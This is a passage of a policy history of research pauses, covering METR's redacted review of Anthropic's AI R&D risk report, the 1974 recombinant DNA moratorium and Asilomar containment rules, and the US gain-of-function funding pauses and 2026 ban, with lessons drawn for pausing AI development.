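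In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic report, partly because its staff survey was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. Readers can assess such an objection themselves, but not any evidence that METR isn't allowed to describe.

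METR depended on Anthropic for access, so it faced the conflict of interest that the proposed neutral release board was meant to prevent. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from the company but noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

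The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that the investigation had happened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that he would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if there was no other way to get the report. He urged the US Congress to obtain the full version. This is reasonable, since METR could at least report that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on that evidence.

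A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She described the redacted information as highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Anthropic could worry about speeding up other developers for commercial reasons, because it would lose part of its lead, or for safety reasons, because faster progress everywhere would leave less time to make AI systems safe. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive had called for companies to "pace the frontier". Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, but considering who would see the evidence partly separates them. Publication would give the evidence to competitors, while confidential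 disclosure to a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models, would mainly risk a leak.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, made that request the same day, asking for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

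## Recombinant DNA: the voluntary pause of 1974 and its end

In July 1974 eleven scientists in the United States asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with DNA. The experiments had harmed nobody, and there were almost no data on whether they would. The request was more demanding than OpenAI's decision to hold back a model it had already built.

The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced it with rules that let most of the work go ahead under precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the great majority of this research, issued a stricter version for its grantees. Biologists soon decided they had overestimated the danger, and by 1981 the NIH had exempted the most common kind of experiment.

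In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to cut DNA from unrelated organisms and join the pieces into a single molecule, called recombinant DNA. A bacterium that takes in such a molecule copies it whenever it divides, so researchers could make many copies of a chosen gene. They hoped that bacteria would one day manufacture human proteins such as insulin.

### One laboratory stops, and others carry on

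In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a cancer-causing gene, and he urged Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz had already decided not to continue. In 1972 she helped discover a much easier way of joining DNA, used it to make the molecules she had planned, and sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

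Pollack's worry about laboratory safety had some basis. When Berg later had his staff tested, all had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had evidently infected them, although none was ill. Other scientists thought caution also harmed people. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for the lives that cancer research would save.

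Berg's restraint didn't stop other researchers. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the new method on bacterial genes for resistance to antibiotics. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to put frog DNA into bacteria. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first. Cohen and Boyer did at least avoid the tumour virus that had worried Pollack. Connor Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 didn't stop others in his field either.

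Boyer described the first of these results in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. About 140 leading molecular biologists from a "tightly knit" community attended, according to Time's *Doomsday*. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned in their letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop the research. The Academy asked Berg for advice, and he assembled the committee.

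### What the Berg letter asked for

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists around the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Both involved plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

The first type of experiment would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also included making plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination existed in nature. The second type would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

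In the letter, Berg's committee asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to defer, experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Morrow had done with frog DNA. Care was needed because animal cells might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. This left much of the field open. It also meant a scientist could tell fairly easily whether a planned experiment fell under the request to defer, which would have been much harder if the committee had asked people to avoid "dangerous" work.

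The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, write guidelines and fund experiments to measure the hazards. The pause was to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the dangers and achieved "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition was loose, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who agreed to wait knew roughly when the matter would come up again.

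The signatories had standing to ask for a pause because it would also restrict their own work. Berg had already stopped his SV40 work. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most promising results, also signed, even though the first type of experiment covered by the pause was close to their recent work.

Even so, some Europeans suspected a trick. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were creating a "closed shop". The colleague's complaint was that the Americans had published the first interesting results and would probably keep exploring the method while a moratorium kept everyone else out. Berg partly answered this by involving Europeans, including the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner, in planning the conference.

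The suspicion would have been stronger if the Europeans had known about the patent. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied to patent the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign papers disclaiming a share in the invention. Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Stanford argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow safety rules. The application covered experiments from before the pause, so it did not break the letter's terms. But Cohen and Boyer, who were among those asking others to wait, stood to gain recognition from it, and their universities stood to gain money.

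The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium despite many protests. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this is uncertain, but it is plausible because the leading researchers met several times a year, Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and the moratorium was short. Donald Fredrickson, who was then the director of the NIH, says in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements that followed the moratorium "were losing their hold on the scientists", so he wanted to issue official rules quickly.

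### Containment in place of a halt

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Almost a third came from outside the United States, and sixteen journalists attended. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the research safely.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) called for estimating the risk of each kind of experiment and requiring precautions to match. The agreement, which was not unanimous, meant that researchers no longer had to prove an experiment was harmless before doing it.

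| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Most work with animal viruses or with DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria or plasmids |
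| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The participants kept some experiments on hold because no existing precautions seemed sufficient. These experiments included copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

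Weakened bacteria made the agreement possible. Walls and air filters depend on people using them properly, whereas a strain that cannot live outside the laboratory offers some protection even after a mistake. Participants realised during the meeting that they could breed such strains, and agreed to share them freely. The NIH later defined one grade of weakened *E. coli* as a strain in which only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The volume of a culture still mattered, because a dense culture contains roughly a billion cells per millilitre. A one-millilitre spill would leave about ten survivors, and a ten-litre spill about 100,000.

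Fredrickson issued the NIH guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three grades of bacteria. The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledged that they were stricter than the recommendations of the Asilomar conference, which had replaced the request to stop with conditions under which work could continue. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply.

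### The insulin breach

The best-known violation came in 1977, when several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid to put the rat gene into bacteria. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich apparently did not know the difference.

That October, *DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard and that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. Yi gives a less flattering account, in which the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria and established that one group of them contained insulin sequences. The laboratory later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. Some scientists doubted even this, because the laboratory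 finished the published experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid.

The university investigated only after rumours had spread, so enforcement relied on gossip as much as on the grant system. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach was more a failure of discipline than a dangerous accident, since the plasmid was only awaiting a certificate, but it shows how quickly competition weakened rules that the field had written for itself.

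The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for copying the human insulin gene, because natural human DNA might carry unknown viruses. Boyer found a legal way around this requirement. Genentech, which he had co-founded in 1976, paid chemists to build the gene artificially, so the DNA contained nothing unknown and the guidelines did not apply. In 1978 the company used this gene to make insulin in bacteria. The guidelines had encouraged a safer method, perhaps unintentionally, without prohibiting the goal.

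### Why the fears subsided

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. He regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. K-12 is a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human bowel. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on such bacteria in June 1977, and by November a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) was citing a new consensus that K-12 was safe.

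The original worry had been about viruses. In January 1978 virologists from seven countries met at Ascot, in England, and concluded that bacteria carrying viral DNA were no more dangerous than the virus itself, which laboratories were already handling, and in most cases less so. Biologists had also recently discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, which bacteria apparently cannot process. A stray animal gene was therefore unlikely to produce a working protein in a bacterium.

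To test the worst case, EMBO researchers attached DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to bacterial DNA and measured how readily the result infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the viral DNA alone, and most were much less so. This is better evidence of safety than the absence of accidents, which might only have meant that the precautions worked. However, the EMBO committee discussed the final results in February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had first relaxed its rules. The NIH's decision depended mostly on expert judgement.

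Those who made that judgement had a stake in it. As Cassata and de Chadarevian show, EMBO's committee planned its tests in 1976 partly to reduce regulation, and warned that strict rules would put European researchers at a disadvantage. The next year, French authorities approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory when the American rules still required P4. That December, EMBO's representative told an NIH hearing that European researchers were already doing work the guidelines barred in the United States. American scientists could see that they might fall behind, and a month after the hearing the two sides held the Ascot workshop.

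Opponents of the research also tried to block a study of its risks by the NIH's own scientists, in one of two lawsuits filed against the agency in May 1977. The study was one of the experiments that could show whether the restrictions were necessary. The court rejected the suit in March 1978.

The NIH then loosened the rules in steps, which *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes for the US Congress. The first revision, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and created a regular procedure for further changes. The 1976 version had no such procedure, which is partly why its revision took thirty months, though it had seemed necessary within six. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead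 of the federal government. It relaxed containment again that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, wanted to go further, and in 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The NIH advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This was sensible, since the evidence about K-12 had no bearing on dangerous organisms. A 1981 congressional technology report, summarised in The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, likewise found that the early fears of dangerous new microbes were ill-founded but that pathogens still needed strict controls. In the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (2026), copying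 DNA in K-12 is still exempt unless the DNA comes from one of the more dangerous classes of pathogen.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

Critics have long objected that the people judging the danger of the experiments also wanted to do them. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had warned about the social effects of genetic engineering, but left him out when he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Roy Curtiss, a scientist in the field, raised the conflict of interest again at an NIH hearing on the draft guidelines and suggested consulting a broader group.

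The 1976 rules proved too strict, although a conflict of interest like this would be expected to make judges too lenient. Of the people missing from the discussion, specialists in infection could have helped most with the technical question. The conflict is easier to see in the later campaign to relax the rules, where the evidence and the researchers' interests happened to favour the same decision.

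Fredrickson answered the demand for openness by holding public hearings, against the wishes of many scientists. At the end of 1978 the government added fourteen members to the advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. By then the field had been arguing about the guidelines for more than two years. Britain had already given laboratory employees and members of the public seats on the group that reviewed experiments.

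Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique for weapons. He thought ethical and political disputes would obscure the discussion of laboratory hazards. This probably helped 150 people agree on safety rules in less than four days. But it also meant that the most prominent meeting on the technology considered only accidents, even though containment does not protect against someone who intends to release an organism.

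Defenders can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In 1982 the NIH committee refused to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines because it considered the treaty broad enough. This is a fair legal answer, but a treaty among governments gives individual scientists little guidance on which results to publish.

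Critics also say the pause was meant to keep politicians from intervening. *Trust in Science*, an article about later calls to ban human embryo editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If this was the aim, it succeeded. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied against them, and none became law.

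Fredrickson thought a statute would have been hard to adjust as the evidence changed. But his own guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years, so the advantage of self-regulation was smaller than he suggested. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) concludes that the binding local regulations that towns around Boston adopted after the controversy helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. The region now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

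### The view from 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar". According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the organisers invited social scientists, artists and campaigners as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the agenda. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

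The organisers had accepted much of the criticism of the 1975 meeting, but not enough to satisfy everyone. One of the fifty younger people invited as future leaders wrote on GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology. David Kong, another participant, asked in *On Trust* (2025) whether, at a time of deep political and ecological uncertainty, the group could contribute as much as its predecessors had.

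Many doubted that the 1974 pause could be repeated. An interviewee in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* recalled that it had once been possible to keep things more or less "under control". He now believed that researchers should not decide alone how science proceeds. He added that the tools have become cheap and widespread, and he thought the stakes were much higher. *Distillations* magazine quotes someone who similarly thought the pause was right "in that time and place" but was unsure whether to do the same again.

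The doubts apply even more strongly to AI. In 1974 one agency funded most of the research, and a few dozen people could persuade the leading laboratories to pause. No single funder or small group has that influence over today's AI companies. A pause like Berg's would also need a list of experiments defined narrowly enough for researchers to recognise them, and a date for reconsidering the pause. AI developers could draw up both, but there is no obvious equivalent of the weakened bacteria, because a copied model works as well outside the laboratory as inside it.

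Graded containment seems easier to adapt, because a laboratory can tighten its precautions as a system becomes more capable without first agreeing to stop. But the biologists had an experiment that could settle part of the argument, and its results were reassuring. The Asilomar statement had allowed for revising the risk ratings up or down, but after 1976 the NIH mainly had to lower its requirements, which researchers welcomed. AI developers might have to accept stricter requirements after they have built products on the work.

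## Gain-of-function research: a pause imposed through funding

In October 2014 the US government paused a line of biology research by withholding money, whereas the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had asked their peers to wait. The government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH, the traditional funder of such work in the United States, lifted the pause in December 2017 and began sending risky proposals to a special review. A much broader suspension followed in May 2025, and in July 2026 the government banned all federal funding for the research.

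Biologists use the term "gain-of-function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. In this dispute, it means research that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Supporters want to learn which natural viruses to watch for and how to prepare for them. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory, or that published results could help an attacker.

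### Two influenza papers and a voluntary pause

The H5N1 strain of avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Health agencies wanted to know whether it could start to, and funders encouraged research on the question. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, NIH raised its spending on influenza research from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007, and the two experiments that caused the dispute fitted priorities set by an NIH panel in 2006 and the World Health Organization in 2009.

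Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each used US government money to produce a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

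The two groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, for a security review. In December the board recommended publishing both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would receive the full versions. Nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research at such a late stage because of possible misuse, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board had no legal power to enforce its advice. Cutting the methods could reduce the data hazard, but the idea hazard would remain because Fouchier had already said publicly that such a virus was possible.

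The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after reviewing revised papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, described the meeting in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Senior NIH officials, including Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. Imperiale found the public health argument compelling, but he was exhausted afterwards and wondered what would happen if something went wrong. The funder's role is uncomfortable, because it argued for its own grantees before a board meant to give independent advice.

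Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced their own 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that they extended the pause and that, in the autumn, three of the leading researchers argued that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. The group ended the pause in January 2013. It had never named a specific finding or safeguard that would end the pause, so the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to restart.

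A month later the US health department issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. Proposals had to meet seven conditions. Under the first, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers the most important, researchers should make an enhanced virus only if it could also arise in nature. Studying a virus that would never arise naturally does little to prepare for a real pandemic, and the laboratory that made it would be the most likely source of an outbreak.

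### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories reported several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency accidentally shipped a dangerous influenza virus. Someone found old vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved enhanced viruses, but these laboratories should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country.

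That July, a group of mostly academic scientists meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said researchers should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Some at the meeting had wanted a moratorium, while others thought this too hostile to experiments. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that nobody could assess its benefits accurately because results are often unexpected. Hundreds of people signed each statement.

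The government announced its pause on 17 October. The pause applied to every federal agency, so that no other agency could fund what NIH had stopped funding. Unlike the 2012 moratorium, it had a condition for ending. It would last until a broad deliberation had produced a new policy. An agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

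The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that NIH later let ten of them continue, leaving eight influenza projects and three MERS projects paused. If that is right, nearly half of the projects could resume before the pause ended.

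The deliberation included two international symposia, a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits, an ethical review and a report by the advisory board. The White House published guidance for a new review system in January 2017, but each department then had to write its own rules. The health department finished its rules in December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause there after three years and two months. Kawaoka told CIDRAP, in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that his team would now propose the experiments it had been unable to do during the pause.

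### Four reviews in seven years

Under the 2017 system, a committee in the health department reviewed any proposed research that NIH thought might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The committee could refuse the work or require changes. By Epstein's account, it reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two that the 2014 pause had held up, with changes to reduce the risk. It allowed only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth in 2024.

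The small number surprised the system's designers. In a survey of American biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several of those respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some probably misunderstood the definition, but Epstein points out that the alternative, that most of the relevant research never reached the committee, would be worse.

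Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that critics also objected to the committee working largely in secret and ignoring research without US government funding. The secrecy was a problem for applicants too. One scientist told Undark that their team asked NIH in February 2022 for money to study mutations that had appeared naturally in the virus that causes COVID-19. The team wanted to test the mutations in a weakened version of the original virus, which they thought posed no danger compared with the strains already circulating. NIH sent the proposal for special review, which had no template for the documents it required. The team submitted them in January 2024 and received a rejection in July, partly because the results might no longer be useful after such a long delay.

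A new government-wide policy, issued in May 2024, was meant to repair the system. It covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it removed the exemption for vaccine development and disease surveillance. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus and found it clearer than its predecessor. But the policy left out the "No Blue Sky" principle. Epstein thinks this was a mistake, because a researcher can now argue that basic knowledge might someday be valuable enough to justify any risk.

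### From a suspension to a ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that called for the policy to be replaced within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States at least until the new policy was complete.

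NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, it began terminating foreign projects and suspending others, including collaborations to which it contributed no money (NIH, 2025). The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It created two categories of research. Agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven dangerous outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is only a possibility, an independent board must first advise on whether the research falls under the ban.

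| Measure | Work covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The researchers ended it after a year |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | NIH lifted it in December 2017, when a new review system began |
| Suspension, May 2025 | Seven outcomes, with any infectious agent or toxin | Still in force after the July 2026 policy |
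| Funding ban, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | No end date, but a review at least every four years |

The 2025 order allowed the suspension to end once the new policy was complete, but the policy extends it until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review board exists. Projects found to fall under the ban will not resume even then. The government's deadlines are 18 October 2026 for setting up the board and 17 November for sending guidance to research institutions. In September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold.

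### What withheld money can reach

A funder can stop work already under way as well as refuse new proposals. The 2014 pause covered both new grants and continuation payments, and in 2025 NIH suspended active awards. But stopping funding does not withdraw results that are already published, and the two H5N1 papers had been public for more than two years when the 2014 pause began.

A US funding pause affects foreign research only if that research depends on American money or partners. The scientist whose proposal took more than two years to review wondered who would do the work if American-funded teams did not, and under what rules. A funder that withdraws from a foreign laboratory also loses its right to set conditions there. NIH had paid for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and decided that the 2014 pause did not apply to it, but the grant required the researchers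 to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A laboratory without NIH money has no such obligation. The requirement is useful only if someone checks, though, and the American non-profit that managed the grant later lost its NIH funding after failing to meet reporting requirements.

Only Congress can restrict what private companies and foundations do with their own money. Epstein suggests using an existing law that regulates anthrax and other dangerous agents. But enhanced pathogens have to be defined by what they might do, and a court could find such a definition too vague to tell researchers what is forbidden. The 2025 order required a strategy for privately funded research, and a proposal for any necessary legislation, within 180 days. The July 2026 policy still left the question to a working group.

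However, the policy extends the government's influence to privately funded research at universities. Any institution that receives federal funds for life sciences must check all its research in that field, whoever pays for it, and report risky privately funded projects every year. An institution that breaches these duties can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years, which few universities could afford. Companies with no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to adopt similar procedures, and are warned that they might not qualify for federal funding later.

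The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an institution or person on the government's list of foreign concerns. A researcher can therefore use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, although building it would fall under the policy. This gap matters more as AI becomes better at biological design, which the White House has asked a group of agencies to monitor.

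### Research caught by a wide definition

Governments have tried two ways of defining the research they want to stop. One is to list pathogens, which is clear but misses anything not on the list. The other is to describe dangerous outcomes, which requires someone to predict an experiment's result. Some virologists object that if they could predict the result, they would not need the experiment. Epstein answers that a review to decide whether an experiment should start has to rely on predictions.

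The rules of 2017 and 2024 covered only pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. The 2025 order dropped that condition. The seven outcomes it lists include making a pathogen more harmful, more stable or resistant to useful drugs, and changing which hosts it can infect. The order might cover a study of how a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, even if the disease it causes spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

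About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which fits that description. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, says the suspended awards in its field had all passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules. The American Society for Microbiology told NIH, on behalf of 40 organisations, that the suspensions would leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM 2025).

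People who want stricter rules share some of these concerns. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, but he told a reporter that the ways of implementing the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy requires researchers to certify in writing whether their work is dangerous, and the review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose funding for five years. Because the definition of dangerous work is vague and the penalty is large, a sensible researcher would avoid harmless experiments that resemble forbidden ones.

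Researchers say that earlier rules already had this effect. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that his grant stopped for a few months after 2014, although he worked with a low-risk influenza strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza put on hold, and suspects that reviewers misunderstood it. In 2017, biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate weakened viruses. Lakdawala says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous, while the university says it followed proper procedures. She now avoids work that might lead to another call from the FBI.

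Anice Lowen of Emory University thinks unpredictable enforcement is especially hard on students, who may be two or three years into a project when expectations change and they no longer know whether they can publish it. These accounts are specific and plausible, but they come from people who dislike the restrictions. There seems to be no study comparing publications or careers in the affected fields with those in similar fields, so the amount of research the pauses prevented is unknown.

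### Why evidence did not end the dispute

Recombinant DNA researchers could test a worst case in mice, and the results reassured them. Nobody can run an equivalent test on an enhanced virus, because the direct way to learn whether it would cause a pandemic is to expose people to it. Estimates of the danger therefore have to combine indirect evidence.

In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author argued, from data on how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study, that each experiment carries a small but real risk of starting a chain of infections. They also proposed safer ways to obtain the same knowledge. Prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection data and overstated the risk. Kawaoka also denied that the alternatives were good enough.

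Such estimates multiply several uncertain quantities, so modest disagreements about each one produce a much larger disagreement about the result. The yearly risk from one laboratory is roughly the chance that someone there becomes infected in a given year multiplied by the chance that this infection starts a pandemic. With invented figures, a pessimist who puts these chances at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 gets a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, while an optimist who puts them at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 gets 1 in a million.

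Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. The pessimist's figures imply about an 11% chance that these laboratories would cause a pandemic over ten years, and the optimist's imply about 0.01%. The choice between them depends on whether accidents in ordinary laboratories are a fair guide to accidents in laboratories with extra precautions, how well a virus that spreads among ferrets would spread among people, and whether health authorities would contain an outbreak.

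Experience does not help much either, because a good safety record is compatible with both positions. If twelve laboratories worked for ten years without causing a pandemic, those 120 laboratory-years would be fairly strong evidence against a yearly risk above about 1 in 40 per laboratory, but they would hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

The benefits are just as contested. Lipsitch became sceptical after studying a drug-resistant influenza virus that had spread around the world. In earlier laboratory tests, one of its mutations had crippled the virus, but the same mutation became an advantage as the strain evolved in nature. He concluded that laboratory findings about influenza can be out of date or misleading by the time they appear. Kawaoka replied that his work had already shown that countries should stockpile vaccines against avian influenza. Both may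 be right, since a general warning can be useful even if predictions about particular mutations are unreliable.

COVID-19 made the argument over gain-of-function research worse. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. People who suspect a laboratory origin see proof that the rules failed, while many virologists think a natural origin is much more likely and see new restrictions as a response to something that did not happen. In 2021 Fauci and Senator Rand Paul argued angrily at a hearing over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, and Fauci used it for work that required special review, so each could be right by his own definition.

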